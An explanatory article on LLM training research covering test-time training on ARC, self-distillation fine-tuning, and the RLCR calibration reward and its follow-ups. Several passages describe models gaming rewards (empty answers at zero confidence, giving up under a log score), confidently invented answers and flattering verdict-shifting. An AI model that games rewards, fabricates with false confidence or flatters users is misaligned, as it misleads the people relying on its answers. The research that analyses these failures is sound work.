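The first result shows how much the method benefited from human knowledge of the puzzles. Someone had to know that rotating an ARC puzzle gives another valid puzzle with essentially the same rule. The researchers had also trained the model on artificial ARC-like puzzles beforehand.

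BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly language-based reasoning tasks, is a better test of whether the method works in general, because it has no such transformations and the model had no preparatory training. With ten examples per task, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.5% with in-context learning and 57.8% with test-time training. Training on single pairs gave only 51.5%, so most of the gain came from training with the other examples in context. A shared adapter helped here. The researchers think this is because the instructions make these tasks easy to tell apart and some of them require related skills, whereas all ARC puzzles look alike to the model.

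The gain varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy rose by 20 to 50 percentage points on some, including one about matching brackets, but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method helps with unfamiliar patterns and does less for step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open.

In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025), Damani said that in-context learning may be enough for simpler tasks, but that updating the parameters "might develop a new skill in the model". The results are consistent with this, but also with a model getting better at using a skill it already had. Akyürek said in the same article that a query that normally takes less than a minute might take five or ten minutes with the extra training, so nobody would want to use it for every query. The group's long-term aim was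 a model that can determine when the training is worthwhile, which is the same allocation problem as before, applied to training instead of samples.

### ARC then and now

On the 400 public validation puzzles, test-time training raised the score of the group's eight-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. With a model that another team, BARC, had trained for ARC, the method scored 53.0%. Adding BARC's system for writing programs that solve the puzzles raised the score to about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2% but below the best human result of 97.8%. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model in 2024, scored 9%.

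The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles differed more from the training data. They also say their public score may be biased, since they had tuned the method on 80 of the 400 public puzzles. That bias may explain part of the gap.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, have two harder successors. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed the 85% target. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next.

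People still adapt models to the puzzles at test time, and Faisal credits the 2026 progress partly to such methods. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch at test time, rather than starting from a pretrained language model. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, close to the score of the MIT group's model.

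### Self-distillation fine-tuning

After each task, test-time training discards what the model has learned. Keeping it is difficult because training a model on a new task often makes it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce answers written by an expert. Training on the expert's text instead of the model's own can greatly change how the model writes and reasons.

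RL causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts, but it needs a reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), that gets its training signal from expert demonstrations, so no reward has to be defined. SDFT uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees an expert's answer and is instructed to respond in its own words.

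The student writes an answer. At each word, the researchers compare the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next words, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's. This amounts to RL with an implicit reward for each word of

log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the teacher gives a word 60% and the student gives it 20%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the reward is about −1.4. The equivalence is exact for one measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities. A different measure worked better in practice, so the RL account explains the idea better than it describes the finished algorithm.

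The method only works if the teacher is good. The researchers checked this on a tool-use task, in which a model turns a user's request into the right call to a piece of software. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model got 42% right without demonstrations and 100% with them, but the perfect score is less impressive because each demonstration answered the question at hand. A more useful finding is that the teacher stayed close to the original model. The distance between them was 0.68 on a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher was not just copying.

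In the main experiment, one model learned three skills in sequence: tool use, science questions and medical questions. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved on to the next. With SDFT, the model kept its earlier skills and its general abilities. In another experiment, a model learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

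SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On science questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher with seven billion parameters and 7 points higher with 14 billion. The trained models sometimes used phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. The researchers also found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first.

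Shenfeld led the project. According to the paper, Damani had a supporting role in which he helped design the experiments through discussions and advised on the writing. Two other groups independently proposed the same basic algorithm at about the same time.

### Later work on self-distillation

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) offer a theory of why SDFT causes less forgetting. They treat reasoning as a path through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few difficult. In their model, self-distillation changes only the difficult steps, while supervised fine-tuning changes every step on the expert's path and can overwrite routine ones that other tasks need. But much of this result follows from their assumption that the teacher's hint points out only the difficult steps, whereas real demonstrations are complete answers.

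A more practical criticism is that SDFT always pulls the student all the way to the teacher. *iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the student takes from the teacher at each word and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Across four models and two tasks, it beat SDFT in seven of eight cases and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.7 points.

Their reruns also independently test the original claims. In three of the eight cases, models learned the new task better with supervised fine-tuning than with SDFT. One of these was a near tie, and the largest gap, 62.8% to 52.5% on tool use, was with the smallest model, as the original paper's results on model size would suggest. The reruns supported the claim about forgetting more strongly. When that small model learned tool use and then science, its tool-use score fell by only 2.1 points with SDFT, almost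 the same as the 2.0-point drop with the improved version.

Khamis and colleagues also cite research suggesting that imitating a teacher with privileged information can suppress useful uncertainty and make a model explore less as it reasons. A teacher that has seen the answer tends to express little doubt, and the student may learn to sound just as confident without having seen it. In their own tests, SDFT improved mathematics scores in 14 of 16 comparisons, so any such harm did not usually reduce accuracy, but accuracy does not measure whether a model still expresses doubt when it should.

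## Training language models to say how sure they are

RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.2 on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so training makes guessing more likely. The reward is also the same whether the model presents its guess as certain or unlikely. In the MIT EECS article, Damani said that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know". RLCR keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts a penalty for misstated confidence.

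### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, in two main ways. The Brier score of a single answer is

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and lower is better.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy across a whole set of answers. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 (70%) right, then gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

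A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

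### The RLCR reward

With RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

An answer given with full confidence earns a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. If the model states 1.0 for the same answer, the average is 0.20.

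More generally, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is honest. That leaves p², so the reward also favours the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both parts as a theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

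The second part matters because a model could otherwise cheat by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated. Under RLCR this earns 0, less than an honest attempt with some chance of success earns on average.

Some calibration penalties don't prevent this. The logarithmic score, another standard measure, adds log(confidence) to the reward for a right answer and log(1 − confidence) to the reward for a wrong one. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.6 + 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or about −0.07. It would get a higher reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

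The theorem extends to other calibration penalties if they are "proper", meaning that stating confidence honestly minimises the average penalty. The reward for correctness must also be at least as large as the biggest amount by which the penalty for a right answer can exceed the penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence q. With the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1. With the log score it has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness is enough.

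The theorem assumes that each possible answer has a definite chance of passing the check. It identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may not find it. MIT EECS's article therefore overstates the proof by calling it a guarantee of accurate and well-calibrated models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, more carefully describes RLCR as giving the right incentive, and recommends checking calibration separately on new data.

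The model's confidence is also only an estimate of whether its answer will pass the check. For one question about an actor's nationality, the model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The answer key had "Lithuanian-born French" and the check required an exact match, so a reasonable answer counted as wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which proposes a rival method, interprets the RLCR reward in terms of users who accept an answer only if its confidence reaches some threshold t. An accepted answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong, and a rejected one scores 0. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for users with every level of caution, giving each level equal weight.

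### Results on questions and mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The RL algorithm, GRPO, sampled 32 responses to each question and made those with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers trained one set of models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They trained other models on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which are easy to check reliably.

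The table compares RLCR with RLVR alone and with RLVR plus a separate seven-billion-parameter classifier that estimates whether each answer is right. The researchers tried two such classifiers, and the table shows the better one for each training set. "Unfamiliar" results are averages over datasets the model did not train on.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
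|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
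| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR was much better calibrated than RLVR in all four comparisons. Its advantage over the classifier was smaller. In mathematics, RLCR and the classifier had the same ECE, and the classifier was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. But the classifier requires training and running a second large model.

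The press article's claim of "no loss in accuracy" is nearly right. The differences on HotpotQA and mathematics are well within the margin of error. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and fell by 1.6 points after training on mathematics. Most of that drop came from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, where accuracy was 43.3% with RLCR and 50.0% with RLVR.

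A variant first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis had the best calibration of the mathematics models, but it lost much more accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, scoring only 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training.

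The article's other figure, a reduction in calibration error of "up to 90 percent", is the best case, from HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks, the reduction was about half. Puri also said in the article that ordinary RL "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for unfamiliar tasks, but on the tasks used for training, RLVR reduced ECE because accuracy rose.

RLCR also had some failures that don't show up in the averages. On CommonsenseQA, it was too cautious, and its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for RLVR. RLVR states 85–100% confidence on almost everything, which happened to match its accuracy of about 90% on this dataset.

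RLCR also does not stop a model from making things up. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model invented a name but gave it 25% confidence. The RLVR model named another wrong person with 100% confidence.

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. OLMo-2-7B improved almost as much, with an ECE of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for RLVR. Qwen3-8B improved less, with an ECE of 0.23 compared with 0.36 for RLVR.

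### Reward or reflection?

RLCR changes both the reward and what the model writes, so either could explain the improvement. The researchers separated the two by adding the written analysis to the RLVR model at test time and removing it from the RLCR model.

| Method on HotpotQA | ECE | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 249 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 224 |
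| RLVR | 0.37 | 92 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking an RLVR model to reflect on its doubts barely helped, while the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated without reflecting. Reading the model's analysis of its uncertainty helped small classifiers predict whether its answer was correct, but a seven-billion-parameter classifier did about as well from the solution alone.

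### Voting with confidence

Sampling many answers, as in best-of-k, requires a way to choose among them. A model trained with RLCR states its confidence in each answer, which can be used to choose without a reward model or a checker. In confidence-weighted voting, each sampled answer counts in proportion to its confidence. If three samples give answer A with confidences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give answer B with 0.9 and 0.7, A wins a simple majority vote, but B wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.8.

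Averaged over seven datasets, this method did better than taking a simple majority vote, picking the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability the model assigned to its own text. Having the model write several analyses of the same answer and averaging their confidences improved calibration only slightly, because the confidences were usually already similar.

Sampling also shows that the models remain overconfident after training. If only one answer can be right, the confidences of the different answers should add up to no more than 1, so a model that gives Ottawa 80% in one response and Toronto 60% in another is overconfident. The RLCR model's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets. The RLVR model's totals were further above 1. The RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high, and a doctor or lawyer could not take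 its percentages at face value.

### Earlier methods and later tests

Before RLCR, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used RL with a log score to train a model's stated confidence in an answer it had already given. The method rewards only calibration and is designed to keep accuracy stable.

Damani and colleagues tested versions of this approach, using the Brier score and starting from their RLVR model. When the reward applied to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty answers at zero confidence. When the reward applied only to the analysis and confidence, which is closer to the design of *Rewarding Doubt*, accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, matching RLCR. But this version was worse calibrated than RLCR, with an ECE of 0.08 against 0.03, and its confidence was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 against RLCR's 0.69.

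They also tested the log score's weakness in an artificial guessing game. A model rewarded with the log score gave up on nearly every question, while the Brier version got 34.4% right. But the log version reached 59.5% accuracy on HotpotQA, so it was unclear whether the problem would arise on ordinary tasks.

It does, at least in small models. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, compared many rewards on models with two to four billion parameters. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, a three-billion-parameter model trained only for correctness got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. With the log score, these figures fell to 20% and 2%. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty, which breaks the theorem's condition, gave 53% and 10%. The model gave up mostly on the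 hard questions. With RLCR's own reward, the figures were 63% and 20%. These results are good independent support for the theorem and for RLCR's exact weighting.

The most serious criticism is that RLCR can make models worse at hard problems. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code. Training with RLCR produced a score of 32.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for RLVR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, the scores were 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with RLVR. RLCR improved calibration on both benchmarks.

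AIME has only 30 questions, so the 7.2-point gap amounts to about two questions and is weaker evidence than it looks. Across five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR averaged 56.5% and RLVR 57.4%, though RLCR scored higher on three of them. RLVR reached 60.4% when the model was not asked to state its confidence, so asking for it may account for much of the loss in accuracy. The loss on programming is harder to discount.

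Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals pull training in opposite directions. If a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its correct responses, making those responses more likely also raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the best final behaviour, not how training reaches it. But they treat the model's accuracy, which its confidence should match, as fixed. As accuracy rises, an overconfident model's calibration gap shrinks, so the conflict may be weaker than they suggest.

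Their alternative, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the confidence. It also compares the confidence partly with the success rate of the whole group of responses, which is less noisy than a single result. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, about four points higher than RLCR, and was slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with 0.139.

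Another weakness, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that RL can learn only from confidence values the model already samples. If all 32 responses to a question state 95%, the model can't learn from them that 50% would have earned more reward. This may explain why an RLCR-style reward failed in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), where the average confidence of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed at 0.91–0.93 for 437 training steps while its accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.81. That paper describes these runs as lightly tuned, so they show that RLCR can be hard to get working but don't establish that it fails on larger models.

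Other researchers have built on the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) covers confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on how confidence compares across questions, and finds that removing the Brier term then makes little difference or helps.

### Several answers in one response

A single confidence score shows how likely an answer is to be right, but not what else might be true. A doctor who is 40% sure that a patient has tuberculosis also needs to know the other possibilities. Sampling more answers from the model may not reveal them, because RL tends to make a model's outputs less varied, a problem noted in the RLHF survey.

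In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues train a model to give several different answers in one response. Puri led the work, and Damani is second author. In Multi-Answer RLVR, the reward is the number of correct answers in the set. In Multi-Answer RLCR, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the average Brier score of those confidences is subtracted from the reward. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each.

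The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question in three tasks: medical diagnosis from incomplete information (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and short programming problems (MBPP). For comparison, they sampled three separate responses from models trained to give one answer. Coverage measures how many correct answers a set contains. Top-1 accuracy is how often a single chosen answer is right, and for the multi-answer models the chosen answer is the first one listed.

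| Task | Method | Coverage, single → multi | Top-1 accuracy, single → multi | Tokens, single → multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | RLVR | 0.62 → 0.79 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 1,191 → 677 |
| Diagnosis | RLCR | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.55 → 0.43 | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1,466 → 544 |
| Programming | RLVR | 0.98 → 1.35 | 0.29 → 0.49 | 512 → 235 |

Coverage improved on every task, and the responses were much shorter because the model did not have to repeat its reasoning for each answer. When the researchers drew 30 diagnoses per patient from each RLVR model, the multi-answer model produced about eight different ones, compared with about four from the single-answer model.

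The drawback is the lower top-1 accuracy in diagnosis. This is probably because the reward is the same wherever the correct answer appears in the list, so training doesn't encourage the model to put its best answer first. Giving several answers may also be harder in itself. When the researchers prompted the single-answer RLVR model to list three diagnoses, its top-1 accuracy also fell to 0.42. The tradeoff may suit a doctor deciding which tests to order, but not a patient who reads only the first suggestion.

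In diagnosis, the model's confidence in its first answer remained very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. But on HotpotQA, ECE rose from 0.13 with ordinary RLCR to 0.31. The model tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, even though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Training didn't correct this, because RL again failed to find behaviour that the model rarely produces.

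### Consistency as a general goal

In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for consistency across their answers to related questions, because some faults don't show in any single answer. Damani is sixth of the nine authors. A flattering model, for example, may give a reasonable-looking reply each time but change its verdict to match each user's opinion. They treat calibration as one form of this consistency, between what a model predicts about itself and how often it succeeds over repeated attempts. Unlike many of their other examples, calibration needs an outside source of correct answers. They acknowledge that a model could become consistent by being uselessly cautious, so they propose combining consistency with ordinary rewards for helpfulness. The paper offers a framework and case studies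 but no new experiments, so whether one general training method could fix such different faults is still an open question.
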